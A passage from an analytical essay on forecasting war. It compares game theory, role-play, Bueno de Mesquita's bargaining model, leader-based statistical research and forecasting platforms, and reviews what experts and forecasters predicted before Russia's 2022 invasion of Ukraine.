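The experiments therefore test the judgement of people trained in game theory and provide little evidence about what a carefully specified model would predict. They may still apply to much of the expert debate before the invasion of Ukraine, because that debate rarely involved a written model either.

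A fair test might also have given the experts more than a short description. Green replied that he had given everyone the same material and that only four of the 90 had complained of too little information. Game theorists who spent longer on a conflict were not noticeably more accurate, but Green conceded that they might have done better if they could have collected the information they wanted.

The more serious limitation is that the disguise kept experts from using what they knew about the particular country or leader. Someone who had studied Saddam Hussein for ten years would have had no advantage, so the experiments cannot show whether such a specialist would predict better than a group of students.

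Critics also pointed to the small number of conflicts. Armstrong recalculated the results with each conflict removed in turn, and role-playing remained much more accurate every time. He also checked whether the researchers had picked cases that were unusually hard to judge, and found that role-playing reduced errors by about half for both the easiest and the hardest ones. These checks make it unlikely that one odd case produced the result. However, the conflicts were mostly commercial and industrial disputes, so they do not represent wars, in which nobody can appeal to a court and a losing ruler may be killed.

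Hindsight may also have influenced the materials. For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible outcomes was written after the conflict ended. People who know how a dispute ended may describe it in a way that hints at the ending. All the groups saw the same materials, so any hints would not obviously favour role-players, but they may have made every method look more accurate than it would be during a live crisis. Green called for tests on unresolved conflicts.

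Another commentator, Bolton, argued that nobody can design a good role-play without knowing some game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the exchange. Whoever writes the role-play must decide who the parties are, what they can do and what they know, as a game theorist does when building a model. If Bolton is right, game theory may help people design role-plays even if game theorists are poor at predicting how they will end.

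Green and Armstrong had a stake in the method they were testing. Armstrong had collected much of the first study's data, and he discloses that he told Green the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong argued that the design had favoured the game theorists, who were volunteers with a professional reputation to protect, while many of the role-players were students in class. Both men invited believers in game theory to repeat the experiments. In his reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green wrote that if game theory cannot predict decisions, its other uses may also be ill founded.

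### Students in a leader's role

The students in simulated interaction did not study the people they represented, and most had little in common with them, so the method is not a psychological model. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends that players be somewhat similar to the real parties, but Green found little sign that this mattered in the steel case. In eight groups he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial and planning roles to people good with numbers. Five of those groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups without this matching.

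If students can often reach the same decision as the real parties, decisions may depend more on the parties' positions and how they deal with each other than on anyone's temperament. That would favour an interest-based view of conflict, even though the game theorists did badly. But many people would behave alike in wage talks and investment decisions, whereas a personal dictator's decision to invade may depend much more on who he is.

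A researcher simulating the crisis over Ukraine in late 2021 would have had to write a role for Putin. The role might have described a cautious president who wanted a neutral Ukraine and had accurate reports on both armies, or a man who thought Ukraine had no right to a course separate from Russia's and whose advisers told him it would collapse. Students playing these two roles might well have made different decisions, and the researcher would have had to choose between the roles before the simulation began.

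## The forecasting record of interest-based models and of data on leaders

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's interest-based model has a record that can be examined, because he has published many forecasts before the events they concerned. To forecast a dispute, he asks experts what each party wants, and a computer then simulates the bargaining. In 1981 he and two colleagues founded a firm that sold forecasts from the model.

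### From experts' estimates to a forecast

The forecaster first arranges the possible outcomes of a dispute along a line, often from 0 to 100. Experts then estimate three numbers for each person or group with a say, as Bueno de Mesquita (2011) explains in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*. Position is the outcome that person or group is currently pressing for, influence is how far it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could, and salience is how high a priority it gives the matter. The person or group's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience.

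The starting point is the weighted median, the position at which a count of the weights from one end of the line passes half of the total. Suppose three factions in a government want 10, 40 and 90 and have weights of 45, 15 and 36. The first faction's 45 is less than half of the total, which is 48, and adding the second brings the count to 60, so the weighted median is 40. If the factions voted by weight, 40 would beat 10 by 51 to 45, and it would beat 90 by 60 to 36.

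Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, reprint experts' estimates for a dispute over how many years the European Community should wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany and three smaller countries wanted 4 years, Belgium, Greece and Ireland wanted 7, and France, Italy and Britain wanted 10. The countries that wanted 10 years had just under half the weight, so the weighted median was 7. If the experts had rated Britain's salience at 94 instead of 90, the median would have been 10. The actual delay was 8.83 years. Bueno de Mesquita's full model had predicted 8.35, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to negotiate longer.

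In a personal dictatorship, one man may have more than half the weight. The weighted median is then his position, whatever anyone else wants, so it is only as accurate as the expert's estimate of that position.

### What the rounds of bargaining add

In the older version of the model, each actor considers whether to challenge each of the others to adopt the challenger's position. Suppose A values success at 1 and failure at 0, and would have a 70% chance of winning if B resisted. The model uses B's salience, say 60%, as the probability that B will resist. Challenging B is then worth 0.82 to A: 0.40 from the chance that B gives in at once, and 0.42 from the chance that B resists and loses. If A does nothing, B may keep its position, which is worth 0.50 to A, or move towards the median, which is worth, say, 0.75. If these outcomes are equally likely, doing nothing is worth about 0.63, so A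 challenges B.

The program makes the same calculation for B, and also estimates how each actor sees the other's calculation. If both expect to gain from a challenge, they clash. If both think A is stronger, B agrees to move part or all of the way to A's position. The actors then move to the positions they have accepted, and the next round starts from there.

This version had no separate term for the cost of a fight, although that cost makes war a puzzle in Fearon's theory. It also inferred each actor's appetite for risk from its position, without any study of its temperament. An actor counted as cautious if its position gave the others little reason to challenge it.

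The 2011 version adds losses from coercing and from resisting. Each pair of actors can make proposals, compromise, coerce, resist or back down. Neither actor knows whether the other is a hawk, who prefers coercion to compromise despite the losses, or whether the other would retaliate if coerced. Each starts by assigning a 50% probability to each possibility and revises these estimates as the other side moves. The actors look only one round ahead, and the program stops when another round is projected to leave them worse off on average. The forecast comes from a weighted mean of the proposals that are still credible.

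Experts must supply a fourth number, called resolve or flexibility, which runs from 0 for an actor who will accept no compromise to 100 for one who will accept any deal. Bueno de Mesquita describes a score of 0 as the view of "a true believer or ideologue", but adds that the actor may be bluffing to extract larger concessions. An expert scoring Putin in late 2021 would therefore have had to decide whether he meant what he had written about Ukraine, so Cowen and Blattman's disagreement would have come up before anyone could run the program.

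Outsiders have had trouble checking the older version because Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the code. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, rebuilt it from his publications, where they found gaps and contradictory formulas. They reproduced most of the published results they checked for the emissions dispute, but the results changed greatly when they altered one arbitrary setting, the probability that an unchallenged opponent stays put. The median also did not settle. It was 8.4 years after the first round and 9.9 after each of the next four, then fell to 7.4 and rose to 9.6 by the eighth. They could not reproduce another published example, though their reconstruction may be at fault.

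### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

The claim that the model is 90% accurate comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who compared its forecasts with those of the agency's specialists. His article reporting the results appeared in the agency's classified journal and became public in a 1995 collection, according to Ray and Russett's *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (1996). In a 2007 profile republished by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita was a senior fellow, Feder said that the CIA had tested the model on "scores of issues" before the outcomes were known. Bueno de Mesquita later put the record at more than 1,700 cases, but he concedes that most published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

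Green pointed out in his 2002 reply to commentators that the specialists were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita objects that Green left out a more important result. Feder found that the model hit the "bull's eye" in about 60% of cases and the specialists only half as often, even though they had supplied its inputs. Feder also found that the model was right whenever the two disagreed.

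Those results are consistent only if the disagreements were about detail or came from a different set of cases. If the model had been right every time it disagreed with the specialists about direction, it would have scored higher than they did on direction. The evaluation is therefore evidence that the model was more precise than the specialists. Some of that precision may come from the model having to name a point on a line, since Feder complained that the specialists' forecasts were vague even when they were right. A fairer comparison would have asked the specialists to name a point too.

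Few of the questions resembled a decision to invade. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) lists 18 of them, drawn from Feder and from Ray and Russett. They include what the Philippines would do about American military bases, whether the Italian government would fall over wage indexing, and how much support South Yemen would give to rebels in North Yemen. Some concerned wars already under way, but none was about whether a government would start one. On many of these questions, several groups had a say and could compromise, which suits a model that predicts an outcome as a point on a line.

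The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied how badly experts predict politics, objected that a 90% success rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were. A forecaster who always predicts no rain in Phoenix will usually be right. Bueno de Mesquita replied that his model had tackled contested questions. His best-known successful forecast, in a 1984 article, was that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, who had chosen someone else as his successor. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani president.

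That was a difficult forecast, but some of his other correct forecasts were easier. In 2004, after the Madrid train bombings, the Pentagon asked Bueno de Mesquita whether al-Qaeda would attack the United States before the November election, and he correctly said no. Most people who assumed that such attacks were rare would have given the same answer.

### Does the bargaining beat a simple average?

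Tetlock also suggested that the model might do no better than averaging. Researchers can test this on European Union lawmaking, because they have recorded the participants' positions and influence on many issues, how much each issue mattered to them, and the outcomes. Christopher Achen found in 2006 that a weighted mean of the initial positions predicted outcomes at least as well as the more complex models in the comparison, including Bueno de Mesquita's older one.

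Bueno de Mesquita then ran his new model on the same data and on nine more issues for which experts had also estimated resolve. The table gives the average error, in points on a 100-point scale, when all parties have equal influence.

| Method | 9 issues with resolve estimates | 37 issues with no existing policy | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Older model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
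| Weighted mean | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |
| Weighted median | 29.4 | 19.8 | 28.2 |

The older model, which Feder had evaluated, did much worse than the weighted mean on all three sets of issues. Simulating the bargaining gave less accurate forecasts than just averaging the experts' estimates. Bueno de Mesquita replies that EU governments deal with each other constantly and trade favours, whereas he designed the model for disputes in which the parties can coerce each other. He considers the 37 issues a better test because the governments had no agreed policy to fall back on. The new model beat the weighted mean on those issues by 2.5 points.

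When Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' estimates of resolve with 50 for everyone, his model's average error on the nine issues rose from 8.9 to about 22, nearly twice that of the weighted mean. Most of the model's advantage on these issues therefore came from the experts' judgement of who would compromise and who would hold out. A psychological model could supply that kind of judgement. But the test covered only nine issues, and Bueno de Mesquita was evaluating his own model on outcomes that were already known.

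One version of the Nash bargaining solution may be more accurate than Bueno de Mesquita's new model. The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no agreement. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer 2010) tested several versions of it on 66 legislative decisions, many of which involved more than one issue. The version that took account of salience did best, and versions based on the parties' power were less accurate on average. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that the salience version had an average error of 19.5 across all 162 issues, compared with 22.8 for his new model.

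He also compared the new model with a forecast of no change. Using data from 1980 for about 100 countries, he predicted how democratic each would be in every year up to 2008. In the 1980s, the no-change forecast had an average error of 8 points, compared with 16 for the model. The model was more accurate in later decades, with an error of 19 points against 29 from 2001 to 2008. He ran this test after the fact, and accuracy in the early years would be more useful for predicting an invasion within the next year.

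Bueno de Mesquita says that his models have also been compared with prospect theory on the Northern Ireland peace agreement and the lead-up to the 1991 Gulf War, and that his model generally outperformed the alternatives in such comparisons. But the Gulf War comparison appeared in 2001, ten years after the war.

### Expected utility and the record of wars

Bueno de Mesquita's work on expected utility began with the outbreak of war, the subject of his 1981 book *The War Trap*. In his 2011 model, each pair of actors plays essentially the same game that he and David Lalman published in 1992 as a theory of how states come to fight. They had tested it mainly on European history.

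D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam applied that theory much more widely in *A Universal Test of an Expected Utility Theory of War* (2000). They wrote software to calculate the game's predictions for pairs of states around the world from 1816 onwards, then compared them with the record of disputes and wars. They found some support for the theory. In *The Behavioral Origins of War* (2004), they compared it with many other explanations, such as the balance of power and democracy. Several of these helped explain conflict, but none was dominant.

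No panel of experts can estimate what every government wanted in every year since 1816, so this research infers interests from indirect evidence, especially alliances. Two states with similar allies are assumed to have similar aims. This measure makes a worldwide test possible but is too crude for a forecast about one ruler. Russia's alliances were much the same in 2019 as in early 2022, so a forecaster could not have used them to tell that its president had become more willing to invade.

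### Leaders' lives and their hold on office

Other researchers collect data on the leaders themselves. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam examined more than 2,500 heads of state in office between 1875 and 2004. They found that the leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. With Cali Ellis, they extended their research to leaders' education, families and careers in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015).

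This is better evidence than an anecdote about one man's youth, and a forecaster can look up a leader's past on the day he takes office. But that past may not be what makes war more likely. A country with dangerous neighbours may be more likely both to choose a soldier as its leader and to fight, whoever leads it. A leader's early life also does not change while he is in office, so it cannot explain why he attacks in his twenty-third year in power rather than his tenth.

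The categories can also be hard to apply. Putin served in the KGB, a security service with military ranks, but did not fight in a war. He falls into one of the most dangerous groups only if a researcher counts KGB service as military service.

In *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force*, Jeff Carter and Charles Smith (2020) use the same kind of biographical data differently. Willingness to use force can't be observed directly, so they estimate it from facts about a leader that are each an imperfect indicator, much as an examiner infers ability from a set of answers. They give each leader a score with a margin of uncertainty. A forecaster could use the scores to compare two leaders who had faced very different crises. But these scores also end in 2004, so researchers would have to extend them and test them on later wars to find out whether they improve forecasts.

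Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans apply interest-based reasoning to the leader instead of the state by asking how a war would affect his hold on power. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), they studied leaders from 1919 to 1992 and found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. This contradicts the popular idea that unpopular leaders start wars to distract the public. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), they found that leaders who feared a coup or a revolt had more reason to gamble on a war than those who expected to lose an election, because they might face prison or death instead of a safe retirement.

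Chiozza and Goemans would expect a leader with little fear of violent removal to have less need of a war. In Putin's case, this conflicts with Tuncdogan's view that a secure ruler could safely risk one. Both arguments are about the leader's own interests. To choose between them, a forecaster would have to know how secure Putin felt, which outsiders could only guess.

Shmueli's warning about explanation and prediction applies to most of these studies, which look for patterns in wars that have already happened. If a certain background doubled a leader's risk of starting a war in a given year from 1% to 2%, a large enough dataset would reveal it, but a forecaster should still expect peace from a leader with that background. In *The Perils of Policy by P-Value* (2010), Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke found this problem in two of the most influential statistical models of civil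 war, where some variables with statistically significant effects added little or nothing to the models' ability to predict.

### Simpler reasoning before wars

A leader's way of speaking can change from week to week, so it might help predict when a war will start, which his biography cannot do. Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock studied this in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977). Integrative complexity measures how someone reasons, whatever his opinion. Coders give a passage 1 if it recognises only one point of view, and up to 7 if it recognises several and works out how they fit together. Unlike the operational code, the score does not depend on whether the speaker sounds hostile.

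Suedfeld and Tetlock scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from two crises that ended in war, in 1914 and 1950, and three that did not, in 1911, 1948 and 1962. Leaders' messages were significantly less complex in the crises that led to war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax and rose during the Cuban missile crisis. Suedfeld and Susan Bluck later found that attackers' complexity also fell before surprise attacks.

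A fall in complexity is more promising for a forecaster than a fixed trait, but five crises are a small sample, and the researchers knew how each had ended when they chose it. Because they studied only surprise attacks, they could not tell how often complexity falls when no attack follows. A leader may also speak more simply because he is tired, under pressure at home or trying to rally voters. As with the operational code, researchers would have to score the quiet years too and decide in advance how large a fall should count as a warning.

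### Why a good indicator gives mostly false alarms

Even an excellent indicator of war will give mostly false alarms, because wars are rare. Suppose that 1% of tense pairs of countries go to war in a given year, and that an indicator predicts 80% of the wars but gives a false alarm for 10% of the pairs that stay at peace. Among 10,000 such pairs, 100 will go to war. The indicator will predict 80 of those wars and give 990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its 1,070 warnings will be right.

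The indicator in this example correctly predicts war or peace in 89.9% of cases. Someone could therefore advertise it as 90% accurate, although always predicting peace would be right 99% of the time. Feder's figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate, meaning how often each outcome happens.

The indicator is still useful. A warning raises the estimated risk of war from 1% to about 7%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. If a second indicator of the same quality also gave a warning, the estimated risk would rise to about 39%. This assumes that the two indicators do not tend to be wrong in the same cases, as several measures taken from the same leader's speeches probably would be.

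The indicator's usefulness also depends on when the forecaster consults it. Suppose that troops have massed on a border and that 30% of such build-ups end in an attack. A warning from the same indicator would then be right about 77% of the time. Information about a leader may therefore add little to a list of the world's most dangerous countries but a lot to a judgement about a crisis already under way.

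### Statistical forecasting today

The statistical systems now in use make their forecasts publicly and in advance. VIEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of how many people will die in armed conflict, for up to three years ahead. Several research teams submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 to its latest prediction challenge. The organisers described the entries and the scoring rules in a paper released before most of that period had passed, so nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome. The teams had to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls, and their scores came from an extension of the Brier score to such ranges.

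Entrants in an earlier VIEWS competition forecast changes in the level of violence in Africa. A combination of their forecasts was more accurate than the average entry, which suggests that different models captured different information.

These systems work best where people are already fighting, because recent violence is a strong predictor of more violence. Forecasting an outbreak in a peaceful country is much harder. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this "the hard problem" of conflict prediction, and they have made some progress on it by tracking changes in the topics that newspapers cover, which can reveal rising tension before anyone has died.

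Most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars, however, and there are very few full-scale invasions to train a program on. As of January 2022, the recent deaths in Ukraine had come from a low-level war in the Donbas that had lasted almost eight years, so a system that relied on those deaths would have forecast continued low-level fighting.

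## What scholars, analysts and forecasters predicted before the 2022 invasion

Statistical systems that relied on past deaths did not include the troops on Ukraine's border or Putin's demands of December 2021. People who forecast by judgement could weigh both, and many of them published what they expected. Most of the prominent ones thought Russia would stop short of a full-scale invasion.

### Counting what Russia would lose

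In *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, Driedger and Polianskii looked for forecasts by three kinds of expert: scholars of deterrence and the causes of war, think-tank analysts of military affairs, and specialists on Russia and Eastern Europe. They focused on the most prominent forecasts in English and added a few by Russians. They found mostly short reports and remarks to the press, because academic journals publish too slowly for a crisis that lasts a few months.

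The usual argument was that Putin would lose far more from an invasion than he could gain. Victor Mironenko, who headed a centre for Ukrainian research at the Russian Academy of Sciences, expected an invasion to turn Ukraine into "another Afghanistan". Kagan and colleagues at the Institute for the Study of War in Washington assessed the likely losses and judged Putin "very unlikely to launch an invasion". Experts who urged Western governments to threaten sanctions relied on the same reasoning, since such threats only deter a leader who cares about the losses.

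*Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball* (2022), a survey of Western think tanks, includes similar forecasts. Keir Giles of Chatham House thought Russia had ways to hurt Ukraine that took fewer resources and were easier to control. Eugene Rumer and Andrew Weiss of the Carnegie Endowment described a rapid attack followed by a puppet government in Kyiv, which is close to what Russia attempted, but they doubted that the Kremlin wanted to occupy so much territory. Gustav Gressel of the European Council on Foreign Relations suspected that Putin was bluffing. If Putin frightened the West into concessions, he would only have to refrain from invading in return. In Fearon's model, too, a ruler can gain more by threatening war than by fighting one, but the troop buildup would have looked much the same whether or not Putin was bluffing.

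On 25 November 2021, Timofeev, the director of the Russian International Affairs Council in Moscow, published an article listing seven consequences that an invasion would have: a long war, Western help for Ukraine, diplomatic isolation, unprecedented sanctions, trouble controlling captured land, a Ukrainian society united against Russia, and division within Russia. He also argued that Russia might attack because its earlier uses of force had done it little harm, it was tired of the Minsk agreements, and it feared that Western military facilities would sooner or later appear in Ukraine. He still thought an invasion improbable. Three weeks into the war, he reviewed the article in The Moscow Times (Timofeev, 2022). By then all seven consequences had come about in some form, and he concluded that analysts had "misjudged the attitudes of decision-makers".

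### What the calculations left out

Driedger and Polianskii think the forecasters missed the Kremlin's growing acceptance of risk and its misplaced certainty. Both were hard to see beforehand. Three well-supported lines of research suggested that Russia would be cautious: its elite used the state to enrich itself, its military operations had shown some care to limit a foreign backlash, and the regime put its own survival first. Before 2022, nobody had measured whether Russia was taking greater risks from one operation to the next.

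One sign of misplaced certainty appeared only after the war started, when Western governments froze the large reserves that Russia had left in Western institutions. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions, although Timofeev and many Western experts had predicted them.

Some forecasters went wrong by assuming that Putin knew what they knew. Harun Yilmaz wrote that the Russian government had "a clear understanding of the risks on the ground". Henry Hale, a specialist on Russian public opinion, was more careful and made his forecast depend on whether Putin understood the likely reaction at home. Alexandra Vacroux of Harvard acknowledged that Russia's leaders might have convinced themselves that Ukrainians would abandon their government. Kagan and colleagues told readers to look for evidence that Putin's calculations had changed.

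According to Driedger and Polianskii, the more successful forecasts were guarded and considered several causes. But one crisis cannot show that guarded forecasters reason better, because less confident forecasters look better whenever an unlikely event happens. An expert who had put the chance of invasion at 30% would have a Brier score of 0.49, against 0.81 for one who had said 10% (lower is better). If Russia had not invaded, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.01.

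Driedger and Polianskii want forecasters to combine theory with detailed knowledge of the country, and to separate assumptions backed by evidence from those that merely sound plausible. They do not blame cost-benefit reasoning itself.

Experts writing in German did better. Between November 2021 and the invasion, researchers at four German think tanks and several academics prominent in the public debate steadily issued accurate and timely warnings. Officials in Berlin nevertheless believed that the harm to Russia would deter Moscow from invading openly. Experts may therefore appear to have failed partly because of the language in which people have looked for their forecasts. A warning is also easier to get right than a prediction, because someone can warn that an attack may well come without predicting that it will.

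### Polls of scholars in 2014 and 2022

Polls avoid the problem of choosing which experts to quote. The TRIP project at the College of William & Mary surveyed international relations scholars about Russia and Ukraine before both the 2014 and 2022 invasions.

From 24 to 27 February 2014, the project asked whether Russian forces would intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine. Only 14% of 905 scholars said yes. By 28 February, Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol in Crimea. A political scientist who had been wrong himself analysed the answers for Good Authority. He found that specialists on security or on Russia did somewhat better than others, and that scholars at the 25 leading institutions did worst.

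Realist scholars, who explain world politics by power and security, were right more often than liberals, who stress institutions and law, or constructivists, who stress norms and identities. Scholars who belonged to no school did slightly better than realists. Liberals were especially likely to give a definite no, while many constructivists said they did not know. Among liberals and constructivists, those who studied international law and organisations were right more often (15%) than those who did not (7%), which suggests that too much faith in international law does not explain the two schools' poorer results.

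In 2014, the school most interested in ideas did not predict the use of force better than the school most interested in power. But this is only one event, and as the Good Authority analysis points out, people who expect military intervention in every crisis would have seemed to foresee it.

The second poll ran from 16 December 2021 to 31 January 2022. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues contacted 4,798 scholars in the United States, and about 16% took part (*TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, 2022). Roughly half of the participants answered questions about Russia and Ukraine, and the rest answered questions about China and Taiwan.

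| Will it use force in the next year? | Russia against Ukraine | China against Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 56% | 11% |
| No | 20% | 69% |
| Do not know | 24% | 21% |

The scholars correctly expected no attack on Taiwan that year, so they were not simply predicting force wherever a large state threatened a smaller neighbour. But the Ukraine question was whether Russia would use force "against Ukrainian military forces" or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating, so a few days of shelling in the Donbas would have made "yes" the correct answer.

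Many people who expected no major war could have answered yes. In *Unpacking Putin's Denazification of Ukraine and My Forecasting Failure* (2022), an analyst at the risk-intelligence firm RANE recalls expecting Russia to formalise its control of the separatist republics and perhaps seize a little more land nearby. His forecast was wrong, but it would have counted as correct in the poll. If half of the scholars who said yes expected something similarly limited, only 28% of all respondents expected a full-scale invasion. The real share is unknown because the poll did not distinguish between the two.

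Cowen made this complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*. He added that specialists on the region did hardly better than the rest, with 36 of 60 answering yes. He thought the specialists were behind a well-informed newspaper reader, because nearly two weeks before the poll opened, the Washington Post had reported American intelligence on a planned offensive with 175,000 troops.

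The second question covered a whole year and many more kinds of force than the first, and its respondents had already read about the build-up. The rise from 14% to 56% is therefore weak evidence that scholars had learned from Crimea.

### Probabilities on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms ask more precise questions and record the answers day by day. On Metaculus, volunteers post probabilities, which the site combines. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives five of these combined probabilities that Russia would invade during 2022. The table adds figures that Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten and that Hanania recorded beside his own forecasts.

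| Date | Metaculus | Hanania |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | |
| 18 January | 52% | |
| 31 January | 44% | |
| 2 February | 49% | 65% |
| 12 February | 65% | |
| 16 February | 60% | 78% |
| 19 February | 75–76% | 90% |
| 21 February | 83% | 95% |
| 22 February | 89% | |

The fuller series of Metaculus forecasts goes up and down, with falls in the second half of January and again in mid-February, around the time Russia announced a partial withdrawal. Metaculus, however, describes its forecast as steadily increasing. Until early February, its volunteers thought an invasion was about as likely as not. That was a more useful warning than most experts gave, though it may have been too uncertain for someone deciding whether to leave Kyiv.

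On the four dates when both forecasts are known, Hanania's average Brier score is 0.05 and Metaculus's is 0.13. He scored better because he gave invasion a higher probability on average. If Russia had not invaded by the end of the year, he would have scored 0.69 and Metaculus 0.47.

Other platforms were slower. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the probability was 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. Forecasts on the platform INFER drifted upwards with little response to the news, while Good Judgment's superforecasters, whom the company picks for their past accuracy, reacted most. Alexander cautions that the platforms' questions had different deadlines, so someone who expected an attack in the summer would have given different answers on different sites. Among individual bloggers, Alexander put the probability at 40% to 50% at the end of January, Matt Yglesias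 gave 40% that month, and Zvi Mowshowitz gave 30% in February.

The site combined its volunteers' forecasts, so its probabilities do not show how each volunteer reasoned. One may have relied on tank counts and another on Putin's essay. Comparing kinds of reasoning therefore requires looking at people who explained their predictions.

### Too few troops, or too many to be a bluff?

Analysts came to opposite conclusions about the purpose of the same Russian army. Four days after the invasion began, Luttwak (2022) explained why he had not believed the American warnings. Estimates of Russian troop numbers had risen from 127,000 to 150,000, but he thought that seizing all of Ukraine quickly would take at least half a million. He saw no sign that the army was emptying its distant bases to assemble such a force.

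A week before the invasion, Illarionov and Waller (2022) made a similar argument from troop numbers. They counted 148,000 Russian troops and 32,000 separatists against 261,000 Ukrainian soldiers, backed by hundreds of thousands of reservists and veterans. In 1943, the Soviet army had needed 980,000 troops for its offensives against Kharkiv and 671,000 for Kyiv. *The world missed the warning of 2014 Ukraine invasion* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that many experts thought the Russian force was too small to take those cities without massive losses.

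Luttwak and Illarionov were right that the force was too small, since Russia took neither city. But a ruler who expects an easy war may think such a force is large enough. The troop numbers were therefore consistent with either a bluff or a real plan based on a false belief, and both men considered only the bluff.

Other analysts thought the build-up was too large and purposeful to be a bluff. Michael Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds wrote in *Russia's Shock and Awe* (CNAS, 21 February 2022) that Russia appeared to be on the verge of a major operation. They cited the unprecedented number of troops, heavier attacks by Russian-led forces in the Donbas, and explosions there that looked like staged pretexts. Their forecast was correct but came only three days before the invasion.

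Rob Lee, another military analyst, had published an article on 18 January about Russia's reasons to act soon. According to Hanania's summary, Lee argued that new military technology would make Ukraine harder to attack if Russia waited. This is a commitment problem of the kind Powell described, and Lee identified the danger without relying on a theory of Putin's personality.

Hanania relied on articles by Lee, Karlin and the historian Adam Tooze. He writes that the articles made a convincing case that Putin, assuming he was rational, would go to war and "go big". Hanania also raised his estimate of the chance of war when it became clear that the United States would not negotiate over NATO's open door, because he no longer saw a deal that could prevent it. His correct forecast thus relied a good deal on reasoning about interests, the same kind of reasoning that had led many others to expect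 peace.

The records of two other successful forecasters are harder to check. When Alexander asked his readers who had predicted the invasion most consistently, several named Dmitri Alperovitch, a Russian-American cybersecurity executive. Hanania also considered him one of the most insightful analysts of the crisis. A friend of Hanania's had dismissed Alperovitch only because of his connection with CrowdStrike, a security firm that some sceptics distrusted. Hanania argued that people should have weighed the satellite images of troop movements and the state of the negotiations.

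Cowen reports a reader's remark that Samuel Charap of the RAND Corporation had got it right by autumn 2021. *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball* instead lists Charap and his colleague Dara Massicot as thinking an invasion possible in the medium term. But the passage it quotes is mostly about Russia's military doctrine and its ability to send forces far abroad, so it is little evidence of whether Charap expected an attack that winter.

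### Forecasts from Putin's character

Luttwak predicted that Russia would not invade because it had too few troops, but this inference also depended on his view of Putin. He thought Putin was no fool and describes him as having been, until then, "a very patient hunter" who waited for an easy target. Putin had taken Crimea without a shot during the turmoil in Kyiv. On this reading, a man who had acted only when he was sure to win would not now attack Ukraine, Europe's largest country after Russia, with an inadequate army.

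Many other predictions of peace rested on Putin's supposed caution. Forbes' *Why Putin Won't Invade Ukraine* starts from the claim that he does not like to take risks, then lists the risks of invading. Goble's *A Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reports that the Russian commentator Vladislav Inozemtsev thought on 25 December that an invasion could bring down the regime and that Putin was "too careful" to attempt it. Both forecasts used a very simple psychological model, which failed to predict the invasion.

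People closer to the Kremlin did not predict the invasion any better. Tuncdogan cites a Reuters report based on more than a dozen sources, including Russians familiar with the Kremlin's thinking. Nearly all the sources thought an invasion was probably not imminent. Andrei Kortunov, who headed the Russian International Affairs Council, saw no grounds to expect one because he thought the losses would be huge and the gains very limited.

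Andrei Illarionov, a former economic adviser to Putin, argued that because Putin had prepared his attacks on Georgia and Ukraine in secret, "when Putin acts openly, he is not ...". Before the 2022 invasion, Putin massed his troops in full view for months. Illarionov's rule was better than vague claims about caution because events could refute it. But he had derived it from a handful of smaller operations, and a force of more than 100,000 troops is harder to hide from satellites than preparations for a short operation.

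Daniel Drezner, an American scholar who had lived in the Donbas, relied on a more recent precedent. In mid-2021 he noted that Putin had already threatened force once that year, that Biden had stood firm, and that the tension had then eased. In his review of scholars' forecasts, Cowen cites this as an example of a very able man getting it wrong.

### Forecasts from Putin's ideas

Some people foresaw war by taking Putin's ideas seriously. In July 2021 the economist Anders Åslund wrote that by denying Ukraine's right to independence, Putin was "setting the stage for war", as Forostyna (2021) recalls in *Putin’s Dangerous Argument Hidden In a Boring Treatise*. Bob Seely, a British member of parliament, told The Spectator before the invasion that Putin wanted to dismember and reabsorb Ukraine, and that he feared Putin would move in late February. Seely cannot have based the month on Putin's ideas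 alone, since he also considered how long it would take to build up the forces.

*The Revenge of History in Ukraine* quotes Radosław Sikorski, a former Polish foreign minister, as saying he became sure of an invasion when he read the essay and learned that Putin had ordered it sent to every serving soldier. He said this after the invasion, so it is weaker evidence than Åslund's warning, which dates from before it.

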